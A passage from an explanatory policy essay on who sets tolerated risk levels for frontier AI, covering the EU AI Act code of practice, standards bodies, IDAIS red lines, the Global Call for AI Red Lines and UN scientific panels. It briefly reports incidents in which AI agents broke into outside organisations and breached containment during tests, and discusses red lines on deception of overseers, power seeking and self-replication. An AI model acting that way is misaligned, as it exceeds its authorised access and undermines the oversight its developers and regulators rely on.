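The Under Secretary can raise the bill's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but cannot lower it. As training methods improve, developers will be able to build equally capable models with less computing power, so dangerous models could fall below the threshold. Only Congress could then change the bill to cover them.

Companies with a stake in the rules can also influence them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants a single set of national rules and estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI. But industry does not always succeed, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

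Pressure against state laws can also come from the federal government. Fiefia's bill would have required large developers in Utah to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it unfixable. The administration had already set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports the argument of Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, that only Congress can override these laws. The industry's complaint about conflicting state rules is reasonable in principle but weaker for frontier laws, since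 New York rewrote its act to resemble California's.

Defenders of legislation can reply that lawmakers need only decide what counts as a catastrophe and how much risk of one is tolerable. An agency would translate those decisions into tests and update the tests as models changed, without waiting for another vote. This deals well with the objections about speed and expertise but less well with lobbying, because companies can lobby the agency instead. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with, which will usually be a developer. She recommends the ordinary safeguards for binding rules, including public comment and a reasoned basis for each change. The FRONTIER Act requires public notice and comment for its regulations.

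The reply works only if the legislature makes the value judgement itself. SB 53 defines the harm but lets companies choose both the tolerated probability and the tests. The FRONTIER Act improves on this by giving the tests to an official and licensed verifiers, but its comparison of benefits and risks is so loose that they would in effect choose the probability too. Congress could solve this without learning how to test a model. It could set a maximum chance of catastrophe that no benefit could justify exceeding. If it was unwilling to choose a number, it could require every verifier to publish the probability it treated as acceptable, so that legislators and voters could at least see the risk accepted on their behalf.

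## The European Union's code of practice and the standards bodies

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to do so. Neither the Act nor its accompanying code of practice specifies how much systemic risk is too much. Each company proposes its own limit, and the Commission can dispute it.

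### From the Act to a company's own criteria

Under the Act, a risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The law presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the American FRONTIER Act. The experts who drafted the code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the computing threshold within a few years unless the Commission updated it.

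The Act states companies' duties in general terms, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a more detailed code. They spent nine months on it, taking comments from developers, civil society and other experts, and the Commission published it in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Signing is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance with the Act by other appropriate methods. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

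A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to the following process:

1. It writes a safety framework that defines tiers of systemic risk and outlines the safeguards each tier calls for.
2. It identifies the risks that a particular model poses. It must always consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
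3. It tests the model, works out how each harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It compares the results with its tiers, allows a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
5. It goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. If not, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The tiers are in effect capability thresholds. Signatories must "define appropriate systemic risk tiers" that are measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", though they may add estimates of risk or of a model's tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive. They must include at least one tier "that has not been reached by the model". For risks other than the four compulsory ones, signatories can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. They must also justify how their criteria ensure that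 each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

The code does not define "acceptable". Its glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria signatories use to decide whether their risks are acceptable, so in practice an acceptable risk is any risk a company can justify to the Commission.

OpenAI has already declared GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the top level in its framework. Read literally, the code's rule about an unreached tier now obliges OpenAI to define a cyber tier above Critical. The rule is useful because it stops companies from running out of thresholds as their models improve. But each company defines its own next tier, and reaching a tier brings in more safeguards and does not by itself halt anything.

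Signatories have to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, which is more than most company frameworks require. However, a score such as "moderate" satisfies the code, and there is no numerical limit to compare it with. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI and the University of Technology Sydney, outlines a fuller system in which developers model the risk repeatedly and regulators compare the results with tolerance levels that society has fixed in advance.

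The code's safety margin improves on most company policies. It must allow for capabilities that improve after testing, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and users who get around the safeguards. In the invented example, the midpoint of the evidence lay exactly on the limit, so the model would have failed with almost any margin. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" and lets the developer decide its size.

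Companies can choose whether to let outsiders influence the decision to go ahead, much as under the Seoul commitments. A framework must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outside parties, including governments, affect that decision, so a company can comply by stating that they have no influence.

### What outsiders get to see and test

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, receives much more information than the public does. A signatory must give it the unredacted framework, and any update, within five business days of approval. For each new model, the company also sends a report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable and gives the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report includes the relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.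 For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months.

The Office does not have to approve any of this before a release. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit an interim version in the meantime and the full version up to 15 business days later, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the Office sees the full report.

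Companies must publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. In December 2025, METR listed Mistral AI among the Seoul signatories that had published no framework. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, it must give the AI Office a complete framework because it signed the code, but the public might still see very little of it.

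The code also provides for checks by independent external evaluators. To count as independent, an evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" and must be free from the company's control in reaching its conclusions. In addition to its own tests, a signatory must have adequately qualified evaluators of this kind test the model for systemic risk. An appendix allows two exceptions:

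- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model with regard to the risk in question.
- The company looked early enough for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A company that relies on an exception has to justify this in its report to the AI Office. The exception for similar models makes sense for minor updates, since repeating every outside test on a slightly changed model would waste the evaluators' time. Its weakness is that nobody outside the company need have judged the reference model safe. The company can use a model that was already on the market when the code appeared, if it knows that model well enough and there is no good reason to think the model's risks unacceptable. The exception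 for companies that fail to find qualified evaluators will apply more often if evaluators are scarce, which may happen just when many companies are releasing new models.

Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and except in unusual cases it may not delay their findings for more than 30 business days. Evaluators can therefore publish results that the developer dislikes, but they cannot stop it from selling the model.

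### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Since August, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and require corrective steps. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the maximum fine for a general-purpose provider at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

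These powers could reach further than those in the American state laws. In California and New York, a company's clearest offence is to break its own framework. In Europe, a company that followed a lax framework might still have failed in its duty under the Act to reduce systemic risk. On that reading, the AI Office could reject a company's chosen level of risk after the fact and in effect enforce a stricter one. The Office would have to argue each case separately, because it has published no level of its own, and a company could reply that its framework matched industry practice. The code partly supports that defence, since it defines "best practice" as what AI providers accept as best. But it generally asks for the "state of the art", which must go beyond best practice.

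The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent a separate group of questions to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

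The harder cases are the summer's break-ins, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relayed the report without independently verifying it, said that both had already supplied documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found them insufficient.

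The Commission has since confirmed that it questioned the two companies. Its November notice, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, lists what it asked for: every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what each company had changed as a result. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June, contributed questions. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also wanted information on reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

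The Commission and some members of the European Parliament disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes four members, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, as saying that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider suffered a loss of control that affected the EU's internal market.

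The code is clearer than the Act on this point, because signatories promise to assess risk throughout development and to stop developing a model whose risk they judge unacceptable. But the code is voluntary, and the Commission can fine companies only for breaches of the Act. If the lawmakers are right, the AI Office has no firm legal basis for acting on dangers that appear before release, which is when the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened. Regnier's position also leaves a gap, because an escape that harmed only people outside the EU might fall outside the law even if the same model could do equal damage in Europe the following week.

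The Office may also have too few people to challenge a company's evidence. The code's drafters recommended 100 staff for its AI safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported plans for another 38 people to monitor companies. By October, the whole Office employed about 125 people.

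The EU's access to models is also uncertain. After the US export control orders, it had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model, and an EU official admitted anonymously that this could happen again. The right to evaluate models is less useful when another government can delay access to them. The EU could still keep an untested model off its market.

In November, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders with the support of two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell. They argued that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU must be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also asked the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. As of early December, the Commission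 had announced no such step against a frontier developer over systemic risk.

### Harmonised standards and the existing guidance

Under the Act, developers can rely on the code until the EU has a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers.

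No harmonised standard yet covers the systemic-risk duties. The Commission's 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, concerned "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those standards ran late, which was one reason the high-risk rules were postponed. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. In December 2026, Mätzler still described the choice for general-purpose models as signing the code or complying with its three chapters another way. The code lets signatories rely on international standards that cover the same subjects, but the best-known ones let the organisation using them decide how much risk to tolerate.

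The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent agency of CAISI, published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which NIST describes as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. NIST notes that laws, industry norms and communities can influence this tolerance. It sets one outer limit, which is that development and deployment should cease safely where catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage them sufficiently. This resembles an intolerable risk threshold, but NIST gives no probability, severity or test, so the organisation has to decide whether it has reached that point.

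The international standard ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, to AI. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and has each organisation specify how much risk it may take and of what type. An outbreak that starts with help from a company's model would count as a risk because it threatened the company's objectives, which may or may not include public safety. The AI Act instead defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), by researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives this mismatch as a reason why Europe could not simply adopt the international standards.

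NIST and ISO reasonably let each organisation set its own risk tolerance, because their guidance has to work for hospitals, banks and video game makers, and no single tolerance would suit them all. This approach suits frontier models much less well, because most of the people at risk don't belong to the organisations that decide how much risk to tolerate.

### Proposals for shared thresholds

*Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared Anthropic's original policy with UK government guidance. It concluded that a government body, such as NIST or the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or an industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum, should eventually standardise how risk thresholds are made measurable. It recommended that, until then, companies define verifiable thresholds, informed by the limits that other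 industries use and stated as absolute increases in risk.

IAPS also surveyed limits on the frequency of events that kill at least 1,000 people and found that the maximum tolerated ranged from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion per year. The "broadly acceptable" level is generally a hundred times lower. IAPS tentatively suggested that Anthropic set its ASL-4 threshold within the maximum range and its ASL-3 threshold within the broadly acceptable range, and thought that the company's thresholds at the time probably exceeded both.

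Anthropic has since replaced the policy that IAPS criticised, but the range is still instructive. It runs from society tolerating such an event once in 10,000 years to tolerating one in a period about twice the age of the Earth. The survey that Koessler and colleagues cite gives a different range. A committee that consulted other industries would still have to choose among figures that differ by a factor of a million, and it could not settle the choice by reading the literature more closely.

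| Task | EU code of practice | NIST and ISO guidance | IAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the tolerated level | Developer, subject to challenge by the AI Office | Each organisation | Developers, guided by limits in other industries |
| Make it measurable | Developer | Each organisation | Eventually a government or industry body |
| Check | Developer, outside evaluators with exceptions, and the AI Office | Mostly the organisation itself | Developers, with outside scrutiny of methods and results |
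| Act on a breach | Developer, and the Commission can restrict a model or fine its maker | Each organisation | Developers, who also alert governments |

Caputo and colleagues (2025) also want consistency. In *Risk Tiers*, they propose working towards a "gold standard" for advanced AI, a common set of risk tiers that would replace the separate ones companies now write. They present the paper as a foundation and say a complete standard needs further work. The paper grew out of a meeting where the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. A group with that mix would look more like a stakeholder panel than a typical standards committee, but an expert meeting has no authority to make companies adopt its tiers.

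### Should a standards body choose the level?

The case for standards bodies is strongest on technical detail. Standards committees routinely settle matters such as how hard testers must try to draw out a model's abilities, and legislators would settle them badly. A standard with a single baseline for added risk would let the AI Office compare two companies' reports directly, which it can't easily do while each company writes its own tiers.

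Consistent tiers would also ease the competitive pressure that helped lead Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause. If the Commission enforced a single set of tiers, developers would not have to guess what their rivals would do. A purely voluntary standard would help much less, because the least careful company could ignore it.

Regular revision is only a limited argument for using standards bodies. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, whereas the code's drafters wanted the safety chapter reviewed about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. A slower process would discourage repeated rewording like that of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. But a five-year cycle would leave tests in force long after more capable models had made them obsolete, so standards bodies would need a quicker procedure for the tests than for the tiers.

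The main objection is that the tolerated level of risk is a political choice, and the people who make it should answer to the public. Most members of standards committees serve because an employer or a national standards body sends them, and large companies can afford to send more people to more meetings than a patients' group can. Corporate Europe Observatory (2025), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias Baked In* that more than half of the members of the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI came from companies or consultancies. Not all of them work for AI developers, and a bank that buys AI systems may want stricter rules than the firms that sell them, but none of them were elected to decide what chance of a pandemic is acceptable.

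Defenders of standards bodies can reply that developers now choose the level alone, so a committee with a corporate majority would be more balanced. That is fair while standards are voluntary, but less so once a standard carries a presumption of conformity. Today the AI Office can tell a company that its tiers are too lax. If a harmonised standard contained lax tiers, a company that followed it would be presumed to comply, and the Office would have to argue against a text that the Commission had itself accepted. A weak standard could therefore protect the public less than a code full of undefined terms does now.

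European law provides some democratic control. The Commission decides whether a finished standard meets its request, and national governments and the European Parliament can formally object to it. But these checks come after a committee has settled the text, and a member of Parliament who wanted to contest a tier would first have to notice that a test score rests on an unstated judgement about risk.

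The Commission could instead choose the tolerated level of risk before the technical work begins. After public consultation and a vote in Parliament, it could state that level in its request to CEN and CENELEC and ask the committee only for tests that correspond to it. The committee would still have some influence over the result, because its tests could turn out stricter or laxer than that level, as the NRC found with its limit on "large" radiation releases. The request could require the committee to publish how it converted the level of risk into a test score, so that others could see any mismatch.

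## International red lines and scientific panels

A limit set by the European Commission would bind companies that sell models in Europe, but attackers elsewhere could still target Europe with a model that was never offered there. Scientists, campaigners and some heads of government have therefore proposed that countries agree on shared limits. Most of them want red lines, which no system may cross whatever safeguards its developer adds.

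### Five red lines from Beijing

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings between senior AI researchers from China and the West. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao founded the series in 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. The founders wanted developers to have to prove their systems safe. In *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement from his research centre, CHAI, Russell said that developers who could not demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems."

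IDAIS's second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its signatories proposed five red lines and left the list open to additions.

| Red line | What the signatories ruled out | What a tester would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system that can copy or improve itself, or create others as capable, without explicit human approval and help | How much human involvement is enough |
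| Power seeking | A system that acts to increase its own power and influence unduly | What counts as undue |
| Weapons | A system that substantially increases people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violates the biological or chemical weapons conventions | How large an increase is substantial, and compared with what |
| Cyberattacks | A system that can carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | How large a loss is serious |
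| Deception | A system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines | How often is consistent |

Testing for the other four red lines depends on the one about deception. A system that could reliably fool its testers would seem to pass tests on weapons and cyberattacks, so nobody could trust the results.

The signatories did not explain whether a model's safeguards count in deciding if it crosses a red line. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, and a model at that level could presumably cause serious losses by itself. Taken literally, the cyberattack line forbids such a model, however reliably it refuses harmful requests. If the line applies to the model as released, with its refusals and monitoring, it works like the capability thresholds that developers already use, and OpenAI could argue that Astra does not cross it.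 Negotiators would have to choose between these readings before anyone could enforce the line.

The Beijing signatories left most enforcement to national governments. Each government would register models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and its regulator would adopt requirements aligned with those of other countries. An international audit would determine whether a country's rules met the global standard, and the country's access to global markets would depend on the result.

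### What the Dialogues have proposed on verification

Six months later, in Venice, IDAIS described the checking in more detail in its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Early-warning thresholds would sit below the red lines, much like Google's alert thresholds. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above them would have to give its national authority a safety case with a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. Independent auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release, which would give outsiders a veto they lack under the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice.

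The Venice signatories also wanted states to be able to check one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs. They suggested independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips, and proposed global funds to develop these methods. They presented much of this as something research might make possible later. A treaty signed now would therefore have to rely mainly on audits and on what governments and companies chose to declare.

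In July 2025 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) met in Shanghai to discuss AI systems that deceive the people who oversee them. According to IDAIS, the participants called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. At the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, participants warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would have some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists their priorities as protecting critical infrastructure, hardening the safeguards on frontier models and building the capacity to evaluate them. It does not mention red lines. The participants may still support them, but defending infrastructure is more useful than a prohibition once a dangerous capability is about to spread.

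### From The Future Society's consultation to the Global Call

Civil society groups made a similar demand after consulting the public and experts. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, helped run two open consultations with partners including the civic technology company Make.org. The consultations took place between September and December 2024 (*Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*). More than 11,000 citizens and over 200 experts took part, according to the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025). The final report, *Citizens and Experts Unite*, recommended shared standards, including "clear thresholds for oversight", and a public report card on whether companies keep their commitments.

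The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds*, written for the same summit, urged each participating government to commit to developing and adopting standard thresholds. It pointed to the national safety institutes, which already collaborate across borders, as a source of technical expertise.

After the summit, Renaissance Numérique and The Future Society asked 44 civil society organisations to rank ten possible governance mechanisms, and the organisations ranked clear, enforceable red lines as a priority. The sample was small, and because the consultations were open to anyone, they attracted people who already cared about the subject. The Future Society then helped lead the campaign for red lines, so the consultation, the ranking and the campaign are not three independent signs of public demand.

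That campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, began on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) manages it with The Future Society. The Verge reported more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations at the launch. By the end of July 2026 there were over 300 individuals and 90 organisations. The individuals include Bengio and Hinton, former heads of state such as Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals, but their companies have not signed. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, signed as an organisation. It is also a Seoul signatory, but in December 2025 it had still not published its own framework.

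The signatories ask governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They endorse no particular lines and leave the choice to talks between scientists and diplomats. The organisers give examples, such as bans on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI and on systems that people cannot shut down. They also cite OpenAI's Critical level as a red line that a company has already put into practice. But OpenAI released Astra at that level, so a government that copied the level would be adopting a capability threshold, which is much more permissive than a red line.

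To meet the deadline, the organisers hoped that states would endorse initial lines at India's AI summit in February 2026 and that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups, would agree on a fuller list in Geneva in July. But under the resolution that created the Dialogue, its chairs write a summary, and governments will not begin talks on "common understandings" until the second meeting, in 2027. Even the last step the organisers suggested, a General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement, would only open negotiations, whereas the Call is for a working agreement.

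By July 2026 the organisers could report six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than 20. Every workshop, they say, independently named the same six areas of unacceptable risk:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- the safety of children

The agreement is encouraging, but all six areas also appear among the campaign's own examples, which people who attend a workshop on red lines have probably read. Agreeing on areas is also easier than agreeing on where the line falls within each one, which remains open.

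### Where governments stood in December 2026

Governments have not agreed on red lines, and the deadline is weeks away. The closest they have come is a statement that Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched on 21 September. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders back it, including those of Germany, Canada, South Africa and the European Commission. They want mandatory testing before release and ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold. The statement is not binding and gives no thresholds. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

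UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea. Two months later he urged countries to put safeguards in place within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That deadline is well after the one in the Global Call. His human rights chief, Volker Türk, had asked in September for common safety limits and independent verification, as Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reported.

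| Task | IDAIS statements | Global Call | Leaders' statement of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the tolerated level | Scientists propose lines, and national regulators adopt aligned rules | Governments, by treaty | Possibly a new UN institution |
| Make it measurable | Early-warning thresholds, still to be written | Scientists and diplomats | Left open |
| Check | Independent auditors, national authorities and an international audit of their rules | National regulators and an international verification body | Independent evaluators, with UN help on verification |
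| Act on a breach | National regulators, backed by the threat of lost market access | National governments | Governments meet, with no agreed response |

### What a scientific panel may recommend

Two international groups of scientists already report on AI risk, but neither may set a risk threshold. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel synthesises existing research in an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it may add briefs on particular themes. It has no mandate to test models or demand information from companies, and its work excludes military uses of AI. UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary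 Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the panel's task as recording where scientists agree and disagree.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is similarly limited because policy recommendations are outside its scope. Governments commissioned the first edition at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit in England as a report on the state of the science. Bengio, who leads the work of more than 100 experts on the report, can sign the Beijing red lines as an individual but cannot present them as the report's advice to governments.

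In the invented example of a model that helps attackers, the UN panel could report that the model would add 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, and give a range around that figure. It could not recommend that states tolerate an increase of no more than 0.1 points, but it could describe the implications of a limit that somebody else proposed, such as which safeguards would meet it and whether any existing test could detect a breach. The organisers of the Global Call want the panel to publish a brief on the scientific consensus about clear and verifiable red lines. The panel's mandate would allow a brief on which lines testers could verify, but not one on which lines states should adopt.

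Climate policy divides the work in the same way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses the evidence without prescribing policy. Governments chose the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C in the 2015 Paris Agreement, and asked the panel to study what 1.5°C would involve.

A body that set limits would need authority from the states it binds, a rule for reaching decisions when they disagree, and some response to a breach. Neither group of scientists has these. The Global Call's organisers suggest the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model, but it is a better model for checking limits internationally than for setting them. IAEA inspectors verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, while each country's own regulator decides how much accident risk a reactor may pose. The Centre for Future Generations claims that industries such as nuclear power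 define their risk thresholds internationally, which is hard to reconcile with this division of roles or with the different figures that American, British and Dutch regulators use.

### The argument from harm across borders

Supporters of international limits point out that a pathogen or a computer worm does not stay in the country whose rules allowed it. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, gave this reason for signing the September statement, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In Finance.ua's *20 країн вимагають створити глобальний регулятор штучного інтелекту*, Nicolas Moës, director of The Future Society, says that no government can regulate AI alone.

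A hypothetical example illustrates how far one lenient country can undo the work of the others. Suppose five countries each host one developer. Four limit their developer's model to 0.08 percentage points of added yearly risk, and the fifth allows 0.4 points. If the risks simply add up, the total is 0.72 points. Halving the limit in the four stricter countries would lower the total to 0.56 points, while getting the fifth to adopt their original limit would lower it to 0.4.

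The calculation may even overstate how much the careful countries' limits help, because attackers can choose which model to use. If they all used the fifth country's model, the limits in the other four would not protect anyone from them. Lenient rules also attract companies, and the organisers of the Global Call argue that a treaty would stop developers from moving to wherever the rules are weakest. It would also ease the competitive pressure on careful developers if it covered their rivals.

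Setting thresholds internationally would also give a say to countries without a frontier developer. Kenya's government, for example, signed the September statement and would have a seat in a UN negotiation.

This argument applies only to harms that cross borders. A model that treats one ethnic group worse than another in a country's hospitals does not endanger neighbouring countries the way a pandemic would. Uniform international limits make sense for pandemics, large cyberattacks and loss of control, but much less sense for harms that a national regulator can contain.

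### Slow talks, weak enforcement and rival powers

Autonomous weapons, one of the Global Call's examples, show how slow negotiation can be. States have been discussing them for 14 years. On 21 November 2026, talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to work on a possible accord until 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The forum decides by consensus, so any one country can block a text. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for the outcome.

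Supporters reply by pointing to arms treaties. During the Cold War, states negotiated bans on spreading nuclear weapons and on having biological ones, and a coalition of smaller countries produced the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines without the largest military powers. The mine ban is a poor guide for AI, because a country that gives up mines makes its own fields safer even if others refuse. Frontier AI models come from the United States and China, so a country that never had a frontier developer gains little protection by agreeing not to build dangerous ones.

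Enforcement can fail even when rivals sign a treaty. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining the biological weapons treaty, which has no body to verify compliance. The later chemical weapons treaty has inspectors, who have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. AI models would be harder to inspect than chemical stockpiles, because a model is a file that takes up little space and is easy to copy, and a state could train one in a data centre that also does ordinary work. The chip-based methods that the Venice signatories want would address this, so the success of an AI treaty depends heavily on research that is still under way.

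The main penalty the Dialogues propose is loss of access to foreign markets. This would hurt a company that sells its models abroad, but it would do little about a model that a developer or government uses only internally, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test.

The United States and China also disagree about whether the UN should have any role. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that, at the Security Council in September, the American representative rejected global governance of AI and opposed shifting responsibility to international organisations, while the Chinese representative called for restrictions and close cooperation. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* predicts that UN efforts will have limited effect as long as the main AI cyber powers will not accept constraints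 on their capabilities.

The General Assembly created the scientific panel without a vote, but even support for it has since become contentious. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft supporting the panel and the Global Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) gives 42. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, and the United States and the European Union objected. The dispute was partly about sharing technology with poorer countries and preventing monopolies, and Russia's sponsorship probably made agreement harder. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had signed the September statement, so the EU was objecting to this draft rather than to international oversight as such.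 The full Assembly is due to vote in December.

The United States and China have reached some agreement on AI despite their rivalry. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of encouraging statements from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for strict limits, quotes China's main AI standards body as warning that AI's progress might exceed human control. After Xi met Donald Trump in September 2026, the two countries announced a dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported. The two governments host most frontier developers and could agree on limits faster than the whole UN could, but people elsewhere would then live under limits that Washington and Beijing had chosen.

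### Scientists who propose and states that adopt

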